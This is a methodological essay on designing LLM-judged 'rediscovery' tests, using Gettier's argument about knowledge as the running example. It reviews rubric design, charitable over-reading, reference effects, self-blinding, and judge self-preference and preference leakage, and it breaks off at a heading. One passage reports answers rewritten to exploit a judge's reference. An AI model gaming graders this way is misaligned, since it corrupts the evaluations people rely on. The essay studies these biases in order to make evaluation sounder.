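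The reference leaves out two assumptions that Gettier makes. The first is that a belief can be justified and still be false, as Smith's belief about Jones is. The teaching notes *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* call this the crucial presupposition of the argument, and point out that an older conception of knowledge, based on deduction from self-evident premises, rules it out. The encyclopedia article *Gettier problem* sets out the second, that if a person is justified in believing one thing and sees that another follows from it, they are justified in believing that too. A text could reach Gettier's conclusion from a different kind of case without stating either assumption, so requiring them would reject genuine rediscoveries.

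The reference also leaves out most of what philosophers have said since Gettier's paper. Hazlett, in *The maturation of the Gettier problem*, argues that what people now call the Gettier problem has little to do with the paper's text. Later writers asked what must be added to justified true belief to make it knowledge, and many concluded that the beliefs in Gettier's cases fall short because they are true by luck. A tester who writes the reference from a modern textbook may therefore test for a later idea and reward any text that mentions luck.

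Two earlier ideas are close enough to need excluding.

- *True belief is not enough for knowledge.* The encyclopedia article *Knowledge and Belief* gives the usual argument, which is that a belief that merely happens to be true isn't knowledge, so knowledge must also be justified. A remark about lucky beliefs may therefore support the definition that Gettier attacked.
- *Knowledge requires conclusive evidence.* Someone who thinks this will also say that a well-supported true opinion can fall short of knowledge. But the complaint is that the evidence was too weak. Smith's evidence is supposed to be good enough for the kind of justification that knowledge requires, and he still doesn't know.

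### Three texts that come close

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell describes a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is going, at a moment when it happens to be right. Russell says the man gains a true belief about the time but not knowledge of it.

Philosophers now often use Russell's clock to explain the Gettier problem. Cambridge University Press's *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018), by the editor of a book on the problem, introduces it this way. A model trained on such explanations has probably seen the clock and Gettier's conclusion together many times, so the clock is a good test of over-reading.

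Russell states the first and third components, but he doesn't say that the man is justified. Most people do have good reason to trust a clock, and Israel Scheffler later pointed out that it is easy to fill in the example so that this man does too. Perhaps a repairer has just returned the clock and promised that it was working. But Russell's text includes no such detail. His conclusion also differs from Gettier's, since he says that turning out to be right is not enough for knowledge, which is the first excluded idea. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell again used the clock to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge, and he declined to discuss what knowledge is.

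Dharmottara, an eighth-century Buddhist philosopher, gives two cases that are even more like Gettier's. In one, people have just lit a fire to roast meat. The fire isn't giving off smoke yet, but the meat has attracted a swarm of insects. A distant observer mistakes the swarm for smoke and correctly concludes that there is a fire. In the other, a thirsty traveller mistakes a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, finds real water under a rock.

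Both beliefs are true. On the usual reading, Dharmottara denies that they are knowledge, so he has the third component. The second is doubtful. Smoke is a good sign of fire, but the observer hasn't seen any smoke, and nothing in the case as told shows whether the mistake was reasonable. The fourth is missing because Dharmottara was discussing an account of knowledge that ties it to successful action and has no separate justification condition. English-speaking philosophers mostly know the cases from recent retellings, such as Georges Dreyfus's in *Recognizing Reality* (1997). Someone who knows Gettier's cases may make Dharmottara's sound more like them when retelling them, so a grader should work from a translation of the original where possible.

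The third text is invented, in the manner of an essayist of about 1900:

It is humbling that a person can hold a correct opinion for excellent reasons and still owe it more to luck than to their own discernment. We should therefore be slow to boast about what we have achieved. Reasons alone may never close the gap between being right and having truly grasped the truth.

This states the first two components clearly, but no passage supports component 3 or 4. The essayist never says that the man doesn't know, although a reader who knows Gettier will be tempted to find both components in the last sentence. "Truly laid hold of the truth" might mean knowledge, but it might also mean understanding, certainty or religious insight. A mystic could have written the sentence, and so could someone who thought that knowledge requires conclusive evidence.

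The grades below are an illustration and don't come from a published study.

| Text | True belief | Justified | Does not know | Concludes that justified true belief is not sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's clock | Yes | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Dharmottara's fire | Yes | Not clearly stated | Yes, on the usual reading | No |
| Invented essay | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No |

Russell and Dharmottara each give a case that a later reader can easily turn into Gettier's, but neither draws Gettier's conclusion. The essay doesn't even give a complete case. All three would match under Balasubramanian and Feizi's loose rubric, because they are related to Gettier's argument "even partially". On Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha's scale, each would plausibly score 1 and count as a discovery. If only full matches counted, as in *HoF-Bench*, none would match. The match rate on the same three texts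 is therefore 100% or 0% depending on the rubric, even if the judge understands every text perfectly.

The fourth component requires the text to conclude that the definition fails, because people often don't see what follows from their own examples. Others had described similar cases long before Gettier, and much of his achievement was seeing what followed from them. A tester might object that anyone who says that a person has a justified true belief and doesn't know has already given a counterexample, from which the conclusion follows in one step. That tester can count the first three components as a match, but should decide this beforehand. Either way, the tester can keep the information by reporting separately any texts that have the case without the conclusion.

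### Skinner on finding doctrines in scattered remarks

Historians of ideas have the same problem as the judge, since they read old texts knowing what came later. Quentin Skinner criticised them for it in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He complained, among other things, that they expect a great thinker to have a doctrine on every major topic in the field, and build one from scattered or incidental remarks.

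Skinner's examples include Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who made some Aristotelian remarks about a ruler's executive role and the people's role as legislator. Modern scholars, who know the doctrine of the separation of powers, have argued over whether Marsilius held it. The doctrine holds that political freedom depends on keeping such roles apart. Skinner replied that the doctrine grew out of debates that began some two centuries after Marsilius's death, so he could not have been contributing to it.

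He also warned against confusing what a text meant with the significance it acquired later. Russell's clock became important to the theory of knowledge after 1963 partly because Gettier had shown how to use such a case. That importance is not evidence of what Russell's paragraph states.

A determined reader could go further and assemble Gettier's whole argument from Russell's writings. In a 1913 manuscript, Russell imagines setting out to look for his dog in the next street, accidentally falling into a coal cellar, and finding the dog there because it has fallen in too. He remarks that he can't be said to have known where the dog was. In *Human Knowledge*, soon after the clock example, he says that sound evidence is not a complete account of what turns a true belief into knowledge. If the reader combines these two passages with the clock example, Russell seems to have said, fifteen years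 before Gettier, that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.

But Russell draws the conclusion from a separate argument, not from the clock. He argues that evidence rests on facts and principles of inference, and that these can't all be known through further evidence without a circle or an endless regress. A judge that had to quote a passage for each component could find a real sentence of Russell's for the fourth one, and it would pass a check for invented quotations. The requirement that the text reach its conclusion from a case of this kind rules that sentence out. The report itself must also connect the components, though they can be pages apart.

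Skinner's warning that the reader may be assembling the idea, rather than the author, applies to grading, but the rest of his argument doesn't. He was asking what an author could have intended, and he proposed recovering that intention from the debates of the time. A grader doesn't have to settle what a model intended, or whether it intends anything. It would also be wrong to reject an idea because the vocabulary for it came later, since a rediscovery test is meant to find out whether a system can reach ideas that its sources don't contain.

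### When a charitable reading is legitimate

Philosophers usually give the opposite advice. The *principle of charity* tells a reader to prefer the interpretation that makes a speaker's statements reasonable and mostly true. Neil Wilson named it in 1959, and W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson made it central to their accounts of how people understand one another. They argued, in part, that interpretation is impossible without it. If a stranger seems to be saying something absurd, it is often more likely that the listener has misunderstood the words. Teachers of philosophy also tell students to reconstruct an argument in its strongest form before criticising it, and to supply premises the author left unstated.

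A grader needs some charity. A vintage model may call a counterexample a difficulty, misspell a word, or write "he" when discussing two men. The grader can take the sensible reading in such cases, because that settles what the words mean. The grader can also supply a premise so ordinary that every reader would supply it, provided it isn't one of the components of the target idea.

A charitable reading is no longer legitimate when it supplies a component of the target idea that the text lacks. A philosopher discussing knowledge would be right to improve Russell's clock example by adding a repairer who vouched for the clock, but a grader who adds him is crediting Russell with the second component, which the grader wrote.

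Charity is also likely to bias rediscovery tests in particular, because testers choose target ideas that turned out to be true or important. A reader who prefers the interpretation that makes the author most nearly right will therefore repeatedly credit the author with the target idea. In ordinary reading such errors might go in many directions, but here they mostly produce false matches.

A grader can check a charitable reading by asking whether someone who had never heard of the target idea would read the text the same way. That reader would take "excellent grounds" in the invented essay to mean good reasons, so the essay does contain the second component. But the reader probably wouldn't take the gulf in the essay's last sentence to be an objection to a definition of knowledge. If two readings remain possible and only one contains the component, the grader should choose the one without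 it and record the doubt.

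## Deciding what the judge is shown

After writing the rubric, the tester has to decide what else to put in the judge's prompt. The judge needs the candidate text. The reference, the original problem, other candidates' texts and the author's name are optional, and any of them can influence the grade.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran judges on seven public datasets and changed only what the judges saw. In one task, which closely resembles checking a rubric component, the judge reads a claim and decides whether a document supports it. Three models judged 1,100 such claims, once with the document and once without. Kumar and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge catches and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without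 the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The choice of model mattered far less than the document, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

A rediscovery test would always show the judge the candidate text, so the judge's errors with the document in view are more relevant here. It still rejected 15% of the supported claims. Combined with the balanced accuracy, this implies that it accepted roughly 26–30% of the unsupported ones.

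### With or without a reference

Without a written reference, a tester has to give the judge at least the name of the idea, and the judge has to supply the content from its training. If the tester asks whether an essay contains Gettier's argument, the judge will compare the essay with whatever version it learned, probably the textbook one about luck. Another model may use a different version. A written reference gives every judge the same version and lets readers see what counted as a match.

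The disadvantage of a reference is that the judge sees the idea just before it reads the text. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, whether a reference improved accuracy depended on how many answers were acceptable. On questions with one right answer, a judge with the reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.645 for a judge that saw only the question and the answer. On news summaries, a judge with the source article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences, and 70% when it also had a good summary written by a person. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated whatever that summary left out as unsupported.

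A rediscovery test accepts only one idea, so it is more like the questions with one right answer. But the candidate text usually contains a lot besides the idea, and a judge may count the extra material against it, as GPT-4o did with the long answers about fire regulations. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test of how well models understand long videos, avoids this by having its judge label only whether the answer asserts, contradicts or omits each claim in the rubric.

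*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares this approach with the reverse, in which the judge splits up the answer and looks for each piece in the reference. The reverse would suit a check for unsupported statements. In a rediscovery test, it would penalise every remark that goes beyond the reference, and it could overlook a component of the reference that the answer leaves out.

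References can also lead a judge to reward superficial resemblance. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges score pairs of answers, one better than the other. Adding a reference raised the accuracy of one judge, DeepSeek-V3, from 69.2% to 74.0%. But when another model rewrote the worse answers to exploit the reference, adding it lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 points. In mathematics, judges gave too much weight to stock phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be".

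For Gettier's argument, the equivalent would be an essay that mentions justification, belief and knowledge but never gives a counterexample. The opposite problem could arise if a vintage model states the argument in old-fashioned prose and the judge misses it. Writing the reference in plain words, with two or three phrasings of each component, should help with both problems, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

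### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving thirteen judges (three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models) deliberately wrong references. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three existing sets, NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from a fourth, FreshQA. SciQ covers school science, and the other three cover general knowledge.

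For each question, Lee and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the reference with a wrong one. A *random swap* used another answer of the same type from the same set. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became the actor Bing Russell. For a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 made up a believable mistake, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o then wrote two full-sentence answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped reference.

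Two references and two answers make four pairings. If the reference is "volcanoes", the judge should accept the answer about volcanoes and reject the one about glaciers. If the reference is "glaciers", it should do the reverse. Under the instructions, the judge decides only whether the answer agrees with the reference, so the facts about Iceland are irrelevant.

Lee and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy over the two pairings with the original reference, and separately over the two with the swapped reference. Their measure, the *reference-polarity accuracy gap*, is the difference:

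RPAG = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

A judge that follows the reference should have a gap near zero. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

GPT-4o's 49.8% looks like guessing, but the separate pairings show that it rejected nearly everything. These are the accuracies on SciQ when the reference was a random swap:

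| Answer | Correct verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the swapped reference | Accept | 14.0% | 47.1% | 98.8% |
| Agrees with the original reference | Reject | 85.5% | 23.1% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected a false answer even when it matched the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B more often made the opposite error, accepting the true answer 77% of the time when the reference gave a different one. In a rediscovery test, that would be a false match. GPT-5 made the same error in about 8% of cases.

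Several results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused these errors. The gap nearly vanished when Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, so the judges could follow a false reference that matched their own answer. The gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models have probably learned less firmly. It was also larger when the swapped-in name was famous.

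Lee and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing GPT-4o's prompt. Telling it to rely only on the reference and not on outside knowledge reduced the gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Worked examples with swapped references left the gap at 49.2. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering increased it to 66.2 with random swaps but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. They read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli case, for example, it wrote that the answer repeated the reference's error and marked the answer incorrect.

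### Whether stronger judges fix this

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models get larger, based mostly on comparisons within model families. On NQ-Open with random swaps, for example, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B.

Lee and colleagues' own results for GPT-5 don't fit this conclusion well. Its largest drop on any question set was 2.8 points, while GPT-4o's was 48.7. The results for two Qwen-3 models trained to reason at length don't fit well either. On SciQ with random swaps, the smaller model had a gap of 40.0 points and the larger one 13.8. The results support the narrower claim that extra size alone did not reliably help models that weren't trained to reason at length. Lee and colleagues tried their prompts only on GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether prompting would remove GPT-5's small remaining gap. GPT-5, which dates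 from August 2025, was the newest judge they tested.

This also limits Kumar and colleagues' finding that what a judge sees matters more than which model is judging. GPT-4o and GPT-5 saw the same kind of swapped references and answers, but their accuracies on SciQ differed by more than 45 points. Kumar and colleagues compared only three judges and did not test them with evidence that contradicted what they already believed.

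### Why a true target hides the problem

In most rediscovery tests, the reference agrees with what the judge learned in training. A judge that ignores the reference for Gettier's argument and relies on its own knowledge will usually reach the same verdict as one that follows the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with ordinary references. In the one wrong verdict, the judge had ignored the reference and used its own knowledge. In the other 29, the judge may have followed the reference, or its own knowledge may have agreed with it.

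The problem appears when the target is an obsolete or invented theory. Suppose a tester checks whether a system can reach the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Every modern judge has learned that burning things combine with oxygen. A judge that behaves like GPT-4o might reject a clear statement of the phlogiston theory because the theory is false. One that behaves like Qwen-2.5-72B might accept a text saying that burning things take something from the air, because that is true.

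A true target can also conflict, though more mildly, with what the judge learned. The reference for Gettier's argument deliberately leaves out luck, and a judge that relies on the textbook version may give credit for luck anyway. The gaps were usually smaller for plausible swaps than for random ones, so a small departure from what the judge learned may cause fewer errors, but the tester is also less likely to notice them.

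Lee and colleagues' experiments show that a judge's knowledge can override the reference it is given. They do not measure how often judges over-read, because each answer stated its content in a full sentence and left no vague argument for the judges to complete.

A tester can use the same method to check a judge before a rediscovery test. The tester gives the judge a text that states Gettier's argument, along with a reference for one of the excluded ideas, such as the view that knowledge requires conclusive evidence. If the judge reports a match, it isn't applying the reference properly.

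### Showing the original problem

Seeing the problem the system was given can help the judge understand the answer. If the problem asked whether knowledge is justified true belief, the system may begin "No, because" and never repeat the definition. A judge that sees only this answer may fail to find Gettier's conclusion in it.

But showing the judge the problem can also suggest the target idea. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge no reference or source and asked it to find wrong answers. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. They suggest that the question prompts the judge to generate its own answer, which it then uses as a reference. They can't be sure, because the wording of the two prompts differed in other ways.

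In a rediscovery test this would probably produce false matches instead, because the answer the judge recalls is likely to be the target idea. A question about what is wrong with defining knowledge as justified true belief will lead the judge to recall Gettier even if nobody mentions him.

The tester can usually replace the full problem with a short note, for example that "the definition" means the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The note should cover only what such phrases refer to, and the judge should give no credit for anything already in the problem. If the problem described a man whose well-founded true belief is not knowledge, the system earns credit only if it adds the conclusion about the definition.

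### Pairs of texts and the names of authors

A judge shown two texts and asked which is closer to the target doesn't have to decide how close counts as a match. This can be useful for comparing two systems, but it can't give a match rate, because one text will win even if neither contains the idea. A vague text may also look worse beside an explicit one than it would alone, or acceptable beside another vague one. The order of the texts can affect the result too, so the judge should compare each pair in both orders. For a match rate, the judge should grade each text alone, in a fresh conversation.

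The judge should not see the author's name either. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges most often gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, regardless of who produced it. But *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival, while Gemini scored another 0.28 lower. A tester therefore can't correct for labels by subtracting a fixed amount.

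In a rediscovery test, a label such as "written by a model trained on text from before 1931" could make the judge sceptical or impressed. *SGHA* (2026), which tests systems that propose research problems, hides the name of the method from its five judges and matches proposals to methods only after scoring.

Hiding a model's name from the judge doesn't hide its style. *MemStrata* (2026) gives its judge answers under meaningless identifiers but concedes that the wording can still hint at where they came from. A judge will easily recognise the prose of a vintage model. The tester could have another model modernise the prose, but that model has also learned the target idea and may add it to the answer. It is safer to leave the prose unchanged and explain to the judge any words whose meaning has changed.

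### Asking the judge to forget

The hindsight experiments showed that people are bad at ignoring information they have been told not to use. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show that two language models are bad at it too. It would be simpler to show the judge everything and tell it what to ignore, but it may not be able to follow that instruction.

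One study used 65 yes-or-no scenarios, such as whether to approve someone's loan. Each had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blind version that mentioned neither. The study measured how far a model's answers to the eight versions were from its answer to the blind one, in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no". For GPT-4.1 the average distance was 3.85, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 47.

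Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased the distance to 4.64. Asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased the distance to 9.24. When the conversation included a redacted version and GPT-4.1 was supposed to consider only that, the distance was 7.25. Some of these prompts reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but they still moved individual answers further from the blind ones.

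Christian and Mazor had more success with *self-blinding*, in which the model sends a redacted question to a copy of itself that has not seen the rest of the conversation. When they gave each model the verdict of a properly blinded copy, its answers came closer to the truly blind ones than they did under any of the instructions.

The models sometimes overruled their blinded copies. In a second experiment, they judged disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user, and 76% when it didn't. The models also redacted imperfectly. GPT-4.1, told to ignore race and gender, left gendered pronouns in a third of the redactions it wrote. A tester should therefore do the redacting and use the blind verdict directly, without letting an informed model review it.

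Christian and Mazor tested only GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and did not test either on grading texts. Their method also removes only information in the prompt. A fresh copy of the model hasn't been shown the reference, but it has the same knowledge of Gettier's argument from training.

Instructions don't seem to remove knowledge from training either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes a test in which nine models were told to forecast 470 events, whose outcomes were already known, using only what people knew before a given date. As the title indicates, the instruction did not work. If it had, the models would have forecast events from before the end of their training data no better than later ones.

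### Summarising the text before comparing it

The tester can apply the same principle by splitting the grading between two calls to a model. One call reads the candidate text without knowing the target, and the other compares its summary with the reference:

1. A reader, in a fresh conversation, sees the candidate text and any notes on the meaning of words. It doesn't see the reference, the original problem or the purpose of the test.
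2. The reader lists every claim that the text makes and copies out the passage that makes it. It records whether the text asserts the claim, denies it or only mentions it. It must keep vague claims vague, and must not name any theory or author that the text doesn't name.
3. A program checks that each copied passage occurs in the text, and the tester saves the list so that nobody can change it later.
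4. A second model, or a fresh copy of the same one, compares the list with the reference. It marks each component as asserted, contradicted or omitted, and does not see the candidate text.

For the invented essay about luck and correct opinions, a careful reader would list the claim that someone can be right for excellent reasons and still owe it mostly to luck, and would not make the essay's vague last sentence more specific. The second model would then find only the first two components.

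A summary can also leave out something the text states, especially if the text is long. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests judges of clinical notes, addresses missed facts by using another call to look again for any fact the judge marks as absent from a note. The fact counts as present only if that call can quote words from the note that state it.

In a rediscovery test, the prompt for the follow-up call would have to name the missing component, which brings back the risk that the procedure is meant to avoid. The tester should separately report any matches that depend on this extra call.

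### Why the procedure only partly works

The reader isn't told which idea the tester is looking for, but it may recognise the idea. Gettier's argument is famous, and a reader given an essay about a well-founded opinion that is right by luck may summarise it as "justified true belief can fall short of knowledge". The second model will then report that most or all of the argument is in the essay, and it can't detect the over-reading because it isn't given the essay.

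The copied passages help only a little. Someone can check each claim against its passage, but a model doing this may also recognise the argument. The procedure should work better for obscure ideas, and best for invented ones. For a famous idea, a person who has never heard of it would be a better first reader.

Summarising may also make grading less accurate for other reasons. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to restate a source document before checking a summary against it, the judge's accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were largely faithful. Accuracy was lower still when the judge restated the rubric instead. They ran this test once, with one judge that did both the restating and the grading, so the result may not apply to two separate calls.

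### How to test the procedure

There seems to be no published test of this procedure in rediscovery grading. A good test would check the summaries as well as the final verdicts, using texts whose components the tester already knows. It would record how often the reader adds a component the text lacks and how often it omits one the text states.

The tester could run the first step twice on the same texts, with one reader that knows the target and one that doesn't. Suppose the informed reader adds a component missing from the text in 20 of 100 summaries, and the uninformed reader does so in 12. Withholding the reference then prevents 8 errors per 100 summaries and leaves 12.

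Some of those 12 will be ordinary misreadings. To estimate how many, the tester could repeat the test with an invented theory that no model has seen, using texts that come equally close to stating it. If the uninformed reader adds a component in only 3 of 100 summaries, recognition of Gettier's argument probably explains about 9 of the 12.

The tester should also give the same texts to an ordinary judge that sees the candidate text and the reference together. The two-step procedure is worth using only if it produces fewer false matches than that judge and doesn't miss many more of the texts that state the idea.

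## Choosing the judge model: self-preference and related models

Once the prompt is settled, the tester has to choose a judge model. Its relation to the system it grades and its prior knowledge of the target idea both matter. It is usually easy to find a judge from a different company, but much harder to find one that doesn't know the idea, because almost any model able to grade an essay on knowledge has been trained on text about Gettier.

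### Separating self-preference from a fair preference

A judge that usually prefers its own answers may have written better ones. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, and counted a model as biased if it preferred its own. They acknowledged that a model such as GPT-4 wrote better answers than most, so its preference for them was reasonable.

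A judge's scores can be compared with human scores. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on 90 answers from programming students, and a language-model judge scored its own feedback higher than human experts did. A judge that scores all feedback too high would produce the same result, so the gap is evidence of self-preference only if it is larger than the gap for feedback that people wrote.

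Another method is to keep the text fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a medical answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from other models. They all rank the same text, so its quality can't explain the difference.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the simpler comparison can be. Judges from four families of open models chose between answers from every pair of those families. No judge graded its own answers; its family's answers came from a different model. A Qwen judge looked heavily biased, because Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons while the other families' answers averaged 46%. A Yi judge looked fair, because Yi's answers won 49.7% and the others averaged about 50%.

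However, the other three judges also favored Qwen's answers, which won 54.4% of the time, and tended to reject Yi's, which won 42.1%. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family a win rate 7.6 points higher than those judges did. Across all four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

A tester can make a similar check on match rates, but has to allow for some judges being more lenient in general. Suppose system A's match rate is 24% and system B's is 19% with a judge from the company behind A, but 15% and 14% with an outside judge. The company's judge gives a rate 9 points higher for A and 5 points higher for B. The additional 4 points for A may be self-preference, and the rest is ordinary leniency.

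### How much self-preference remains

A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers to it is right, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer even without self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate the two causes. They asked judges to choose between their own wrong answer and another model's correct one, then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and asked again.

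On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answers to be the better choice with an average probability of 62%. For other models' wrong answers, the average was about 43%. Only the difference of 19 points counts as self-preference, since the 43% is due to poor judgment.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. Roytburg and colleagues also reran an experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who had found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. In the rerun, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own inferior ones, by 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on another. These sets had only 59 and 104 inferior summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

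Some self-preference remained, and larger models tended to show more of it. On MMLU, Llama 3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. Undeserved credit of this kind would produce false matches in a rediscovery test. But Roytburg and colleagues had judges choose between two answers, not match an answer to a reference, and most of those judges date from 2024 or earlier. Their figures therefore can't serve as estimates for a current judge.

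### Judges related to the tested system

A judge may also favour a system that was trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers to 30,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the answers for one student, Gemini 1.5 Flash for another and Llama 3.3 for a third. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

The *preference leakage score* measures how much a student gains when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher judges, its average is 50%. Its gain is 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%. The score is the average of the two students' gains. For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, but about zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama.

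Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series | 2.8% |

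In another test, the students learned from the judge's choices between two of their own answers, rather than from answers the judge had written. The score was 5.2%.

The vintage model talkie learned to converse partly in this way, from Claude, so grading its essays with a Claude model risks some preference leakage. Levine and colleagues report that talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training, but the scores came from the same Claude judge that was used to train it. Some of the improvement may therefore be talkie adapting to Claude's preferences.

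Models can also be similar without any known connection. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judge models graded answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, compared with 41%).

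Showing the judge a reference answer should prevent many of these errors. It may not help when the judge misunderstands the reference in the same way the candidate misunderstands the idea. If both have learned that Gettier's point was about luck, the judge may accept an essay about luck that never reaches the conclusion in the reference.

### Recognition and predictability

One explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognises its own writing, but this can't explain most of the bias toward students and relatives. Li and colleagues asked their judges to identify text by their own students, and the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. A small program trained to identify which of the three teachers' students had written a text was right 82.4% of the time, so the students did have distinct styles. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for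 the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A second explanation is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and *perplexity* summarizes how uncertain it was over a whole text. A perplexity of 6 is equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens each time. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) measured the perplexity of news summaries that both GPT-4 and human experts had rated from 1 to 5.

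GPT-4's coherence ratings depended more on how predictable a summary was than the experts' ratings did, a tendency that Stureborg and colleagues call *familiarity bias*. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those the experts rated 5. Among summaries rated 2, the averages were 8.15 for GPT-4 and 6.80 for the experts.

Predictability may also explain much of the preference for related models. Awuni and colleagues found that judge models assigned each token of a related model's answer a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. When they added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of being related shrank by 61%. As they point out, this doesn't show that predictability caused the preference. A family's training could make certain answers both easier for its judges to predict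 and better by those judges' standards.

If familiarity bias also affects match verdicts, it would matter most for famous ideas. Textbooks have repeated "justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge" so often that any modern model will predict it easily. This could add to the undue credit judges can give stock vocabulary, and make them more likely to miss the argument when it is written in old-fashioned prose. Showing the judge the reference could make this worse, because models predict phrases more easily when those phrases are already in their context.

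None of these studies tested whether a text's predictability affects a model's judgment about what the text states. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording the probability the judge assigns to each candidate text, which a tester can do with an open model. If the texts the judge wrongly accepts are also unusually predictable, it may be responding to familiar wording.

### Unrelated judges, leave-one-out panels and averages

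The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that had no part in building or training the tested system. This is safer than trying to correct a related judge. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on its student models with human verdicts, their measure of bias was 17.8. It was 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias and 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, but that requires more labelled data.

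If a test compares systems from several companies, there may be no good judge that is unrelated to all of them. *Reconstruction* uses a *leave-one-out panel*, in which several models grade the texts but none grades a system from its own family. But different systems can then have different judges, so a system can score higher merely because a strict judge was left out.

Averaging the verdicts of one fixed panel avoids that problem but only reduces self-preference. If one of four judges adds 8 points to its own family's match rate, the panel's average for that family still rises by 2 points. Giving every tested family one judge on the panel makes the comparison between systems fairer, though all their match rates may then be slightly too high.

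The choice of panel can change many results. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with one in which a judge was related to one of the two candidates, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these changes are probably noise, since their judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

### Why a panel still knows the answer

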